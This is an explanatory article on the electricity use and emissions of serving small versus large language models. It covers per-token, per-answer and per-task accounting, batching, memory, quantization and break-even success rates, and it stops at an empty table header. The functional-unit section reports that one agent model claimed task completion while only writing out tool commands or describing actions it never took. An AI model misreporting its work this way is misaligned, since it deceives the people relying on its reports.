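# Model size, energy use and carbon emissions in serving language models: the footprint of a useful answer

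## What is being compared, and in what units

Serving a language model means running a trained model to answer users' requests. This uses electricity, and generating electricity usually releases greenhouse gases. Developers tend to publish a model in several sizes. A larger model normally uses more electricity for each word it writes, which raises the footprint of a useful answer, but more of its answers are good enough to use, which lowers it.

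Suppose an operator sends the same thousand requests to two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. The 7B model uses less electricity per word, but it gets more of the requests wrong. Wrong answers use electricity too, and the user may then ask again, try a bigger model or give up. Which model is more efficient depends on whether the comparison counts all the text or only useful answers. *Unveiling Environmental Impacts of Large Language Model Serving* (Wu, Hua and Ding, 2025) compares these two models and counts only text from answers that met thresholds for quality and speed. Most published figures use a simpler measure, and the choice of measure can reverse the result.

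### Models, tokens and the two phases of serving

Parameters are the learned numbers that make up a model, and "7B" means seven billion of them. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. A model family is a set of models that one developer has released in different sizes, with similar design and training.

Comparing models within a family shows the effect of size more clearly than comparing models from different developers, because fewer other things change. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026), a study of the energy used when people thank a chatbot, chose Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B for this reason. They share an architecture and a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Different developers' tokenizers may split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, so a "per token" figure may not refer to quite the same amount of text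 for each model.

A model's size can mean its total number of parameters or the number it uses for each token, called its active parameters. The two are the same in a dense model, but a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts, so its active count is much smaller than its total. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) metered the energy use of 86 models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has 117B parameters and uses 5.1B of them per token. Qwen3.6 comes both as a dense 27B model and as a mixture-of-experts model with 35B parameters in total and 3B active, so the version with more total parameters uses about a ninth as many per token. The active count strongly affects electricity use. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) puts Mixtral 8×7B, which activates two of its eight experts per token, at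 roughly the same energy per token as a dense 8B model.

A language model answers a request in two phases. In the first, prefill, it reads the whole prompt in parallel, and its speed is usually limited by how fast the processor can do arithmetic. In the second, decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. At each step, the processor must read the parameters from memory again, together with stored intermediate results for all the text so far (the KV cache). With few requests in progress, moving this data takes longer than the arithmetic. Servers therefore work on many requests at once, so that reading the parameters once produces a token for each of them.

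Energy per token depends on more than the model, as Yang and Armour point out. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) reports measurements of Qwen2.5-7B on Nvidia's GH200 server processor. With twelve requests in progress, decoding took 0.323 joules per token after about 6,000 tokens of earlier text and 0.638 joules after about 14,000. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) reports 2.48 joules per token for a model of the same name and size running on consumer hardware.

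### From joules to grams

A joule is the energy that a one-watt device uses in one second. Published figures for AI more often use watt-hours (Wh), each equal to 3,600 joules. Emissions are measured in grams of CO2-equivalent, which counts each greenhouse gas as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Multiplying energy use by the grid carbon intensity, the grams emitted per kilowatt-hour (1,000 Wh) of electricity, gives the emissions.

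Take the consumer-hardware figure for Qwen2.5 7B, an answer of 400 tokens, and the grid intensity that Wu and colleagues used for their own server's region, 518 grams per kilowatt-hour:

- 2.48 joules per token × 400 tokens = 992 joules
- 992 joules ÷ 3,600 = 0.276 Wh
- 0.276 Wh ÷ 1,000 × 518 grams = 0.143 grams of CO2-equivalent

The 0.5B model of the same family used 0.27 joules per token in the same tests, which comes to 0.016 grams for an answer of equal length. On a grid at 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, emissions from the 7B model's answer would drop to 0.095 grams. These figures are the same whether or not the answers are correct.

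### The functional unit

Life-cycle assessment, the standard method for adding up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal, begins by fixing a functional unit. This is a stated amount of useful service that every alternative has to deliver, such as a square metre of wall kept covered for ten years. A litre of cheap paint has a smaller footprint than a litre of good paint, but comparing them by the litre is useless if the cheap paint needs three coats. The international standards ISO 14040 and 14044 set out the procedure.

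Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for applying it to machine learning. They let the unit vary with the person asking, so a developer might choose a set of trained models and a user might choose a processed batch of queries. That flexibility is reasonable, but a batch of queries still counts as delivered even if half the replies are wrong. A comparison of large and small models needs a unit that includes some test of quality.

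Four candidates are in use: the token, the request, the correct answer and the completed task.

**The token** is the easiest unit to measure, and it suits engineers who want to know how well a given model runs on a given machine. Energy per token reflects how efficiently the hardware and software produce text, but not how much text the model writes. A wordy model can even look better, because the energy of reading the prompt is spread over more output. In *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, a 4B model from the newer Qwen3.5 series used about 1.9 joules per token, near the middle of the range of models tested, but its energy per prompt was unusually high because it wrote much more than the others.

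Energy per **request** counts the energy for everything a model writes, and a request corresponds to something a user does. But requests differ enormously in energy use, so an average is uninformative unless the mix of requests is known. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates, gives reference values of 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer and 150 Wh for one job handed to a coding agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly and acts on the results. The agent figure rests on a single analyst's usage logs. The unit also favours models that use little energy but often answer wrongly. In *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a test of three compact models on mathematics questions, Phi3 3.8B used the least energy per question on two of the three question sets, but its much lower accuracy cancelled that advantage.

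**The correct answer**, or more generally the acceptable answer, is a unit that accounts for failures. An acceptable answer meets a stated quality test, and energy per acceptable answer is all the energy used, including on failed answers, divided by the number that passed. On the probability and statistics questions in the same test, Gemma3 4B gave 6.53 correct answers per watt-hour, or about 0.15 Wh each, while Qwen3 4B gave 1.96, or about 0.51 Wh each. The two models are about the same size, but Qwen3 wrote around three times as many tokens.

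Energy per correct answer can also mislead, because it can favor a much less accurate model. Imagine a model that uses 0.1 Wh per question and gets 40 in 100 right, and another that uses 0.3 Wh and gets 90 right. The first needs 0.25 Wh per correct answer and the second 0.33 Wh, so the first ranks higher despite getting sixty questions wrong. Someone also has to find out which forty answers are right. For a similar reason, Yang and Armour don't rank models by score per unit of energy, and instead report score and energy on separate axes.

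**The completed task** as a unit extends the same accounting to agents, which may plan, call tools and start over several times before they finish. *Energy per Successful Goal* (Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes one reasoning problem on which the agent failed twice and then succeeded. The three attempts used 487 joules over 21 calls to the model, an average of 23 joules per call. Counting only the successful attempt gives 159 joules, about a third of the total.

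Energy per completed task depends on what counts as completed. In another of their tests, four models were given the same 30 multi-step conversations. Granite 8B finished all of them, at 1,860 joules each, and by that measure it ranked second. Not one of the 30 ended in success, however, which leaves its energy per successful task undefined. In the cases the researchers checked by hand, it had written out tool commands as text without running them, or described actions it never took. How useful the completed task is as a unit therefore depends on how well completion is checked. For open-ended writing, the researchers' check covered things like length and required terms, but not accuracy.

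An overlapping group at Texas A&M University has put the token and the task side by side on the same runs. Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*, gave 29 coding and data tasks to two versions of one model, with most parameters stored in 4 bits or in 8 bits. Storing parameters in fewer bits, called quantization, shrinks the file and usually lowers the energy per token. They connect the two units with an identity:

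energy per completed task = energy per token × tokens per completed task × (energy of the whole task ÷ energy of the model calls)

The last factor covers tools and waiting time. On a database query about sales, the 4-bit version used 14% less energy per token than the 8-bit version but needed 59% more tokens. Its last factor was 0.94 times as large. Multiplying gives 0.86 × 1.59 × 0.94, or about 1.29, so the 4-bit version used about 29% more energy for the same result. In the worst case that the measurements supported, it used 3.5 times as much. Both versions have the same number of parameters, so this comparison doesn't directly measure the effect of size, but the identity also holds for a 7B and a 32B model.

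### What the meter covers

The energy total that is divided by the functional unit depends on the measurement boundary, which is the list of equipment and activities that count. Bahi recorded the boundary for each of the 132 estimates in the database that give an energy value.

| Boundary | What it adds | Estimates that count it, of 132 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor only | The graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips that run the model | 127 |
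| Whole server | Ordinary processors, memory and other parts around those chips | 112 |
| Whole data centre | Cooling and power conversion | 94, with 11 more approximating it |
| Whole data centre | Machines that stand idle in case of a surge or a breakdown | 1 in full, 17 in part |
| Hardware manufacture | Making the equipment, spread over its working life | None |
| Training | Producing the model in the first place | Outside the database's scope |

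One modelling study supplies 91 of the database's 134 rows, so these counts reflect its methods as much as the field's. Researchers who run their own tests often measure only the processor, which has a built-in power sensor. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) justifies that choice by noting that such chips account for 50–70% of a data centre's power. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) warns that its processor-level estimates do not cover a whole service, data centre or life cycle.

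The last two rows of the table bring in emissions that do not come from serving at all. Operational carbon comes from the electricity used in serving, and embodied carbon from making the hardware. Fernandez and colleagues add both to a share of training:

emissions per unit of service = emissions from serving it + (hardware time used ÷ hardware lifetime) × emissions from making the hardware + (emissions from experiments and training ÷ all requests over the model's life)

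The final term shrinks as people use the model more, so two models with the same footprint from serving can have different total footprints per answer just because one is more popular.

Energy figures cannot be ranked together if they cover different parts of the system. Yang and Armour ran the same models on a GB10, a small desktop machine that combines processor and memory in one package, and on a large graphics card, the RTX PRO 6000. The GB10's measured energy use was 0.61 times the card's when they metered only its GPU, and 1.03 times when they metered the whole package. The card's reading included its memory, but the GB10's GPU-only reading did not. Panigrahy and colleagues captured only about 5% of the energy when they metered just the agent program, because the model ran in a separate process on the GPU.

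Conversion factors do not fully reconcile energy figures that have different boundaries. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) give two figures for the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant: 0.24 Wh for everything up to and including the data centre's overhead, and 0.10 Wh for active processors alone. Bahi multiplied the narrow figure by 1.72, the ratio of total to processor energy in Google's own breakdown, and got only 0.17 Wh. The narrow figure came from Google's most efficient data centres, where machines are busier, and a boundary factor does not correct for that difference.

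Bahi scaled 33 estimates of the energy used by a short chat answer to the same boundary, and they still ranged from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh. The lowest is for an open 8B model, and the highest is a 2023 calculation based on early assumptions about ChatGPT. Five estimates for a typical large chat service fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh, so most of the hundredfold spread comes from differences in the model and the method.

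Measuring two models of one family on the same machine with the same meter avoids most of these traps. If widening the measurement boundary multiplies both results by the same factor, their ratio does not change. But some overheads are fixed amounts, which add proportionally more to whichever option uses less energy. Panigrahy and colleagues found that counting the clean-up after each task (writing logs, shutting down) added 36.4% to the energy of a single model call and only 2.8% to that of an agent's longer run. A fixed energy overhead per request would likewise narrow the relative gap between a 7B and a 32B model, and a processor-only meter would not show this.

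## Why more parameters take more energy per token, and when the gap narrows

A model with four times the parameters needs roughly four times the computation for each token. Measured energy usually rises less, because some of the energy a processor uses doesn't depend on the model it runs. The energy gap between a small and a large model varies with how busy the processor is, how much text it holds in memory and how the software stores the parameters.

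### The cost of one token

Each step of decode produces one token for every request in the batch, the set of requests in progress at the same time. Besides reading the parameters, the processor does about two operations per active parameter for each token. Reading and arithmetic overlap, so the slower of the two sets the length of the step:

- reading time = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory bandwidth
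- arithmetic time = 2 × active parameters × batch size ÷ arithmetic speed
- energy per token = power × step time ÷ batch size

Only the arithmetic time grows with the batch.

The estimates below compare two dense models, with 8B and 32B parameters, running on Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre processor. Both models are stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives the H100's peak memory bandwidth as 3.35 trillion bytes per second and its peak arithmetic speed as 989.5 trillion operations per second. The estimates assume that the processor reaches both peaks and draws 400 watts throughout, and that the requests contain too little text to affect the result.

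| Estimate for one H100 | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters to read at each step | 16 GB | 64 GB |
| Reading time | 4.8 ms | 19.1 ms |
| Arithmetic time, one request | 0.016 ms | 0.065 ms |
| Arithmetic time, 64 requests | 1.0 ms | 4.1 ms |
| Energy per token, one request | 1.9 J | 7.6 J |
| Energy per token, 64 requests | 0.030 J | 0.12 J |

The 32B model uses four times as much energy per token as the 8B model, whether the GPU serves one request or a batch of 64, because the time spent reading the weights and the time spent on arithmetic both grow in proportion to the parameters. With a single request, reading takes about 295 times as long as the arithmetic. Adding 63 more requests therefore adds almost no time to the step, and energy per token falls 64-fold for both models. Past about 295 requests, arithmetic takes longer than reading, and a bigger batch no longer reduces energy per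 token. If the H100 draws its rated maximum of 700 watts, energy use levels off at 0.011 joules per token for the 8B model and 0.045 for the 32B.

The model reads a prompt's tokens in parallel, so a 1,000-token prompt keeps the arithmetic units as busy as decoding 1,000 requests at once. Larger batches therefore barely reduce the energy needed to read it, which on the same assumptions is about 11 joules with the 8B model and 45 joules with the 32B.

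### What the meter shows

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how many joules several Qwen3 models used per token written while answering 100 school mathematics problems on one H100.

| Model | One request | Batch of 16 | Batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.70 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.85 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture-of-experts, 3B active) | 6.67 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
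| Qwen3-32B with 4-bit parameters | 8.16 | 0.60 | 0.23 |

The dense 32B model has 4 times as many parameters as the 8B model but used only 2.7 to 3.0 times as much energy per token. For a single request and for a batch of 64, measured energy was 1.7 to 3.4 times the estimates, and the excess was larger for the 8B model. Part of the excess at batch size 64 arose because the test had only 100 questions, too few to keep the batch full until the end.

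Real processors also fall well short of their peak speeds. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) timed Qwen2.5-7B on an H100 handling one request. Reading the parameters and stored text at full bandwidth would have taken 3.93 milliseconds per token, but the step took 14.83 milliseconds. Part of the delay comes from the host computer, which has to launch each of the many small operations in a step. When Chen recorded the sequence of operations once and had the processor replay it, decoding ran 1.26 times as fast. The same change made decoding only 1.03 times as fast on the L4, a much slower card on which reading already takes most of the step.

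Such delays take up a larger share of each step in a small model, because its steps are shorter, and this would pull the ratio below four. The power readings fit this explanation. At a batch of 64, the H100 drew 446 watts with Verma's 32B model and 259 watts with the 8B. The processor was far from fully occupied with the 8B model. The 32B model used about three times as much energy per token because it drew about 1.7 times the power and took about 1.7 times as long.

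The gap can narrow much further over a wider range of sizes. On servers with four H100s, *TokenPowerBench* found that the 70B model in the Llama 3 family used 7.3 times as much energy per token as the 1B model, though it has 70 times as many parameters. The paper says energy rises faster than the parameter count, but in these measurements it rose more slowly.

### Static power and quiet servers

*The Joule Point* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) tested 20 AI models, mostly for image recognition, and found that a processor's power use can be modelled as a fixed amount plus an amount that rises with the speed of work. The processor draws the fixed amount, called static power, whether the model is running or waiting.

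A 32B model waiting for requests draws almost the same power as an 8B model waiting on the same processor. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, measured an idle H100 at 72 watts with no program loaded and 122 watts once a program had opened a connection to it. Filling up to 64 GB of its memory then changed the power draw by less than a watt. Idle H100s in a working cluster averaged 146 watts with a program loaded.

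Static power narrows the gap most when requests are rare. Suppose an H100 with a static power of 120 watts receives one request every 1.25 seconds. It uses 150 joules of static energy per request, whichever model it runs. If answering takes another 20 joules with the small model and 80 with the large one, the totals are 170 and 230 joules. The large model then uses about 1.35 times as much energy per request as the small one, compared with 4 times if static energy is left out.

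| Requests arrive every | Static energy per request | Small model, total | Large model, total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 seconds | 1,500 J | 1,520 J | 1,580 J | 1.04 |
| 1.25 seconds | 150 J | 170 J | 230 J | 1.35 |
| 0.25 seconds | 30 J | 50 J | 110 J | 2.2 |

The example keeps the 20 and 80 joules fixed. On a real server, both figures would also fall as traffic grew, because busier processors work in larger batches.

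In practice, processors use a substantial share of their energy while waiting. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) recorded 756 processors at a university for 31 days. Long-running serving jobs used 48% of their energy while a program was loaded but the processor was almost inactive. The paper also replayed five request patterns from OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Azure on a 13B model, and the share ranged from 7% to 65%. If a larger model needed four times the energy for active work and the same energy for waiting, its total would be about 3.8 times the 13B model's in the busiest case and about 2 times in the quietest. The replays kept the number of processors fixed, so an operator who switches some off at quiet times would waste less energy.

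The narrowing also depends on both models using the same kind of processor, and a small model can often run on a smaller processor. Chen ran Qwen2.5-7B on an L4, which has 24 GB of memory and, according to Apartsin and Aperstein, a maximum power of 72 watts. That is less than an H100 draws while waiting with a program loaded. In the example with a request every 1.25 seconds, the L4 would use at most 90 joules per request, if it kept up with the traffic. The large model on its H100 would still use 230 joules, so the ratio would be at least 2.6. A 32B model at 16 bits takes up 64 GB, which is too much for an L4.

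Operators can also unload a model between requests. Vadari calculated that unloading Qwen2.5-7B from an H100 saves energy if the next request is more than 1.2 minutes away, based on a measured loading time of 30 seconds. For a 70B model with an assumed loading time of 45 seconds, the threshold was 4.5 minutes. This favours small models on very quiet services, though users have to wait for the model to load, and the H100 still draws 72 watts with no model loaded.

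### Sharing a step between requests

Large batches spread static power and the energy of reading parameters over more tokens. Power rises with batch size at first but levels off at around 18 requests, according to a curve that *The 1/W Law* (2026) takes from earlier H100 measurements. Beyond that point, each additional request adds tokens but very little power.

The broadest measurements of this effect come from *Where Do the Joules Go?*, by Jae-Won Chung and colleagues at the University of Michigan. They tested 46 models on seven tasks, including image and video generation, in 1,858 configurations on Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the B200. For language models, they measured the processors' energy use only while the batch was full, then divided it by the number of tokens generated. Larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. For a coding model with 30B parameters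 on one B200, the saving began to level off at a batch size of about 512 requests. For DeepSeek R1, a much larger model spread over eight B200s, energy per token was still falling at the largest batch that fitted in memory.

Verma's measurements imply a much larger saving, 43- to 47-fold for the 8B and 32B models, when going from one request at a time to 64. Handling one request at a time is the least efficient way to run a server. Yang and Armour likewise found that single requests took 6.6 times as much energy per token as full load, averaged over seven configurations on an eight-H100 server.

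Batch size can affect energy use per token more than model size does. In Verma's figures, the 32B model at a batch of 16 used 0.88 joules per token, less than a fifth of what the 8B model used per token for a single request. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) found the same reversal with Llama 3.1 in *Understanding Efficiency*. The 8B model used 0.12 Wh per request when it handled requests one after another. The 70B model, on four H100s with software that batches requests as they arrive, used as little as 0.024 Wh. With the same batching software, the 8B model used 0.0096 Wh, so the 70B model used 2.5 times as much energy with almost nine times the parameters.

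Delavande and colleagues report an even lower figure for the 8B model, 0.0011 Wh per request, when requests arrived exactly half a second apart. That is about 4 joules every half second, or 8 watts on average. They also report that the same type of processor draws about 120 watts when idle, so the per-request figure can't include all the static energy and shouldn't count as evidence that evenly spaced requests make serving a hundred times more efficient.

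Chung and colleagues found that larger batches drew more power and made users wait longer for each token. A strict latency limit therefore hurts large models more. In the estimates above, the 32B model needs at least 19 milliseconds for a step on one H100, so it could not deliver a token every 15 milliseconds, while the 8B model could do so with dozens of requests in progress. Splitting the 32B model across several processors would shorten the step but usually uses more energy per token. When the batch size stayed the same, adding processors raised energy per token in all of Chung and colleagues' comparisons on B200s and 93% of those on H100s.

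### How stored text limits the batch

Each request in the batch needs its own KV cache. For every token of text, each layer of the model stores two lists of numbers in it, called keys and values:

cache per token = 2 × layers × numbers in each list × bytes per number

For each token, Llama 3 8B caches two lists of 1,024 numbers in each of its 32 layers. At 2 bytes per number, that makes 131,072 bytes, or about 0.13 MB, per token. The H100 has 80 GB of memory. An 8B model at 16 bits leaves 64 GB free, enough for about 488 requests of 1,000 tokens each. A 32B model leaves 16 GB, enough for about 122 such requests if its cache per token were no larger. Its cache is usually larger, and the software needs some memory too. The bigger model therefore has to process fewer requests at a time, which widens the gap in energy per token.

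Long texts also have an effect in the other direction. Unlike the parameters, each request's cache is used only by that request, so a larger batch doesn't spread the energy of reading it. In Qwen3-8B with a single request, the cache accounts for 0.5% of the data read per step at 512 tokens of text and 24.2% at about 32,000, according to *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (2026).

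But the cache grows more slowly than the parameter count. Singh gives 0.33 MB per token for Llama 3 70B, only 2.5 times the 8B model's figure. With 16 requests of 8,000 tokens each, the 8B model reads 16 GB of parameters and 17 GB of cache at each step, and the 70B model reads 140 GB and 42 GB. The larger model therefore reads 5.5 times as much data, although it has almost 9 times as many parameters. Long texts thus narrow the gap if both models run at the same batch size, but can widen it if the larger model has to use a smaller batch.

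Chung and colleagues measured how a full memory affects energy use by running Qwen3 32B on one B200 on two tasks. The model answered directly in conversation, but wrote out long reasoning before answering graduate-level science questions.

| Qwen3 32B on one B200 | Conversation | Problem solving | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 | 0.25 |
| Average tokens per answer | 627 | 7,035 | 11 |
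| Energy per token at a batch of 128 | 0.209 J | 0.312 J | 1.5 |
| Energy per token at the largest batch | 0.151 J | 0.312 J | 2.1 |
| Energy per answer | 95 J | 2,192 J | 23 |

Problem solving took 23 times as much energy per answer as conversation, because its answers were 11 times as long and each token took about twice as much energy. Longer texts raised the energy per token 1.5 times at equal batch sizes, and smaller batches account for the rest of the increase per token. The pattern held across the models tested on B200s, where problem solving used an average of 4,625 joules per answer and conversation used 184. The kind of answer a model writes can therefore affect energy use far more than a fourfold difference in parameters.

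*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that longer answers can lower energy per token. This is compatible with these results. A longer answer spreads fixed energy over more tokens, but very long answers fill the memory and force the server to work on fewer requests at once, which raises energy per token.

Adding a processor can relieve a shortage of memory. On a single H100, Chung and colleagues could run OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B with a batch of only 64. Using two H100s raised the limit to 2,048 and cut the lowest achievable energy per token by 68%. A single B200, which has 180 GB of memory, could already handle a batch of 3,072, and adding a second only wasted energy. Measuring a large model on the smallest machine that will hold it can therefore greatly overstate the energy it needs.

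### Active and total parameters

A mixture-of-experts model has to keep all its parameters in memory, including those it doesn't use for a given token, so both its total and active parameter counts affect energy use. Chung and colleagues compared five Qwen3 models on problem solving, each in its most efficient configuration on B200s. Among the dense models (8B, 14B and 32B), energy per token rose with size. The dense 32B model uses about ten times as many parameters for each token as the mixture-of-experts model with 30B parameters, of which 3B are active, but it took only 3.56 times as much energy per token.

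The biggest model in the comparison has 235B parameters in total and 22B active. It used more energy per token than the dense 32B model, despite having fewer active parameters, because it needs more processors to hold all its parameters. Chung and colleagues still expect it to use far less energy than a dense 235B model would.

The 30B mixture-of-experts model had a much smaller advantage in Verma's tests on one H100. The dense 32B model used 1.9 times as much energy per token with one request, but only 1.3 times as much at a batch of 16 and 1.4 times at 64. The mixture-of-experts model also used more energy per token than the dense 8B model at every batch size, although it has fewer than half as many active parameters.

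The formulas for reading and arithmetic suggest why. With one request, the processor reads only the experts chosen for that token, but as requests are added, their tokens go to different experts and it soon has to read nearly all of them. If 16 requests to Mixtral 8×7B each chose two of its eight experts at random, the chance that none of them needed a particular expert would be 0.75 to the power of 16, or about 1%. The processor then reads almost as much data as it would for a dense model of the same total size, and at moderate batch sizes reading takes longer than arithmetic. Leaving parameters inactive saves much energy again only in batches of several hundred requests, when arithmetic becomes the slower job.

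This may explain most, but not all, of the difference between the two sets of results. The processors, software and answer lengths also differed. The mixture-of-experts model reads far fewer parameters when serving a single request, so it should have had a much bigger lead there than Verma found. Delays like those Chen measured are a likely cause, since routing tokens to experts adds more small operations. Neither the total nor the active parameter count is enough to estimate energy without the batch size.

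### Fewer bits per parameter

Quantization reduces the data that must be read without removing any parameters. A 32B model takes 64 GB at 16 bits, 32 GB at 8 bits and 16 GB at 4 bits. At 4 bits it is as small as an 8B model at 16 bits, so the reading-time formula would predict equal energy per token for the two when reading time limits generation speed. Quantizing to 4 bits would also leave much more of an H100's memory free for the KV cache, allowing larger batches.

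The savings are smaller in practice because the processor has to convert the compressed parameters back to 16 bits before using them, and it still does as much arithmetic. Verma's 4-bit version of Qwen3-32B used 36% less energy per token than the 16-bit version with one request, 32% less with a batch of 16 and 24% less with a batch of 64. It still used 1.7 to 2.3 times as much energy per token as the 16-bit 8B model.

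Chung and colleagues found the opposite trend with FP8, an 8-bit format. They compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the same models:

| Batch size | Comparisons in which 8 bits used less energy | Median change in energy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | +30% | +13% to +56% |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | +1% | −12% to +32% |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −11% | −29% to 0% |

With the 235B Qwen3 model on eight H100s, the 8-bit version (FP8) used more energy than the 16-bit version at batches of 8 and 16, and less from 32 upwards. FP8 speeds up the arithmetic, but the processor also has to convert the intermediate results to 8 bits, rescale them and convert them back. In a small batch, these extra steps use more energy than the faster arithmetic saves. Verma converted only the parameters to 4 bits and kept the arithmetic at 16 bits, which probably explains why the 4-bit model saved most with a single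 request, when reading the parameters matters most. Yang and Armour found that at full load FP8 cut energy by an average of 27% across 28 pairs of models, with almost no change in scores.

The table leaves out a 480B coding model, which used more energy at 8 bits than at 16 at every batch size. The serving software could not split the 8-bit version across processors in the same way as the 16-bit one, so some processors used static power while waiting for others.

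Depending on the software, compressing a model can even increase its energy use. Delavande and colleagues compressed models to 8 bits with the widely used bitsandbytes library and often measured two to three times as much energy per written token as at 32 bits, although the processor moved less data. The conversion broke the work into many small operations with idle gaps between them. Their 4-bit versions used about as much energy as the 32-bit ones.

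The speed gained by compressing a model's parameters depends heavily on the program that handles them. In Chen's timings of Qwen2.5-7B on an L4 GPU, each token took 62.3 milliseconds at 16 bits, while three ways of running the model at 4 bits took 59.4, 45.2 and 17.4 milliseconds. Only the fastest came close to the fourfold gain that a quarter of the data should allow.

Lower precision can also reduce the number of correct answers, which matters when models are compared per acceptable answer. In another of Verma's tests, a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B got 82.0% of mathematics problems right, compared with 85.8% at 16 bits. On general-knowledge questions, it scored 56.4%, compared with 57.7% at 16 bits, a difference well within the variation between runs.

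## How often a small model may fail before it loses its advantage

A model that gives an acceptable answer 30% of the time needs 3.3 attempts on average to produce one. A model that succeeds 90% of the time needs 1.1. If each attempt uses energy E and succeeds with probability p, the average number of attempts is 1 ÷ p, so

energy per acceptable answer = E ÷ p

The larger of two models therefore uses less energy per acceptable answer when

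large model's success rate ÷ small model's success rate > large model's energy per attempt ÷ small model's energy per attempt

Verma's 32B model used about three times as much energy per token as the 8B model, and the ratio per attempt is the same if their answers are equally long. A 32B model that is right 90% of the time then uses as much energy per correct answer as an 8B model that is right 30% of the time, so the small model can fail on 70% of its attempts before it loses its advantage. On a lightly loaded server, where static power can reduce the energy ratio to 1.35, the small model needs a success rate of about 67% to match the large one.

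| Energy ratio, large to small | Break-even for the small model if the large one succeeds 90% of the time | Break-even if the large one always succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 67% | 74% |
| 2 | 45% | 50% |
| 3 | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 22.5% | 25% |
| 10 | 9% | 10% |

As Panigrahy and colleagues point out, the last column is an upper limit. If the small model's success rate is above it, no larger model at that energy ratio can beat the small model, even one that is always right.

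Their measurements of TinyLlama 1B and Qwen3 30B on the same machine include one question where the larger model used less energy per right answer and one where the smaller model did. On a commonsense question, TinyLlama used 124 joules per attempt and was right in 12 of 60 runs, while Qwen3 used 320 joules and was right every time. Qwen3 used 2.6 times the energy per attempt but was right five times as often, so it used 320 joules per right answer against TinyLlama's 621. On a factual question given to an agent, the energy ratio was almost the same, at 2.5, but TinyLlama was right half the time, so it used less energy per right answer, 1,083 joules against 1,363. The models come from different developers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

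The 1.35 ratio applies only if failed requests are not retried, because it includes the static energy of waiting between requests. If the server retries a failed request when it would otherwise be idle, the retry adds only active energy, which in the quiet-server example is 20 joules with the small model or 80 with the large one. The ratio is then 4, and the small model breaks even at 22.5%.

### Retry limits and long tasks

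Real systems limit the number of retries, but Siraj and Barbati (2026) prove in *When Is Smaller Greener?* that the limit doesn't change the energy per success. With at most K attempts, the average number of attempts is (1 − (1 − p)^K) ÷ p and the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Dividing the first by the second gives 1 ÷ p attempts per success, the same as with no limit.

A limit on attempts affects how many people get an acceptable answer. With three attempts, a model that succeeds 30% of the time answers 66% of requests correctly, and one that succeeds 90% of the time answers 99.9%. If the larger model uses three times as much energy per attempt, the two use the same energy per acceptable answer, but the small model leaves about a third of requests without one. To answer 90% of requests within three attempts, a model must succeed at least 54% of the time on each attempt.

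Small differences in reliability matter more in long tasks. If a task fails whenever one step fails, a model that gets 95% of steps right completes 36% of 20-step tasks, and a model that gets 99% right completes 82%. Siraj and Barbati derive the task length at which two such models tie:

break-even length = ln(energy ratio) ÷ ln(ratio of per-step success rates)

For these two models, the break-even length is 56 steps if the better one uses ten times the energy per step, 27 steps if it uses three times as much, and 7 steps if it uses 1.35 times as much. The formula counts every failed attempt as running to the last step. An agent that detects an error and stops early wastes less energy, so the small model keeps its advantage on longer tasks than these.

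Siraj and Barbati tested this on 15 models that had to keep a running total of a customer's order. At 20 steps, Qwen3 1.7B used 0.5 kilojoules per completed task and Qwen3 8B used 1.3. At 100 steps, the 1.7B model used 39 kilojoules and the 8B model used 10.4. Each model had only 15 runs, so the 100-step figure for the 1.7B model comes from very few successes. Across this task and one that required tool commands, the formula predicted 72 of 88 observed crossovers to within the margin of error, though the predictions and observations came from the same runs.

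If both models run on the same grid, the break-even point is the same for emissions as for energy, because the carbon intensity cancels. If the small model ran on a grid emitting 518 grams per kilowatt-hour and the large one on a grid emitting 345, an energy ratio of 3 would become an emissions ratio of 2, and the small model would need 45% success instead of 30%.

### Questions that a model keeps failing

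Estimating the energy of retries as E ÷ p assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. But some questions are harder than others, and a model that has just failed a question is likely to fail it again. A model set to always pick the most probable token may repeat the same wrong answer.

Suppose a small model uses 0.1 Wh per attempt. Out of 100 questions, it has a 90% chance of solving each of 50 easy ones and a 10% chance of solving each of 50 hard ones. Its average success rate is 50%, so the simple formula gives 0.2 Wh per right answer. A large model that uses 0.3 Wh and solves any of the questions 90% of the time needs 0.33 Wh, so the small model seems to win comfortably. But its right answers become more expensive with each round of retries:

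| Round | Attempts | New right answers | Energy per new right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
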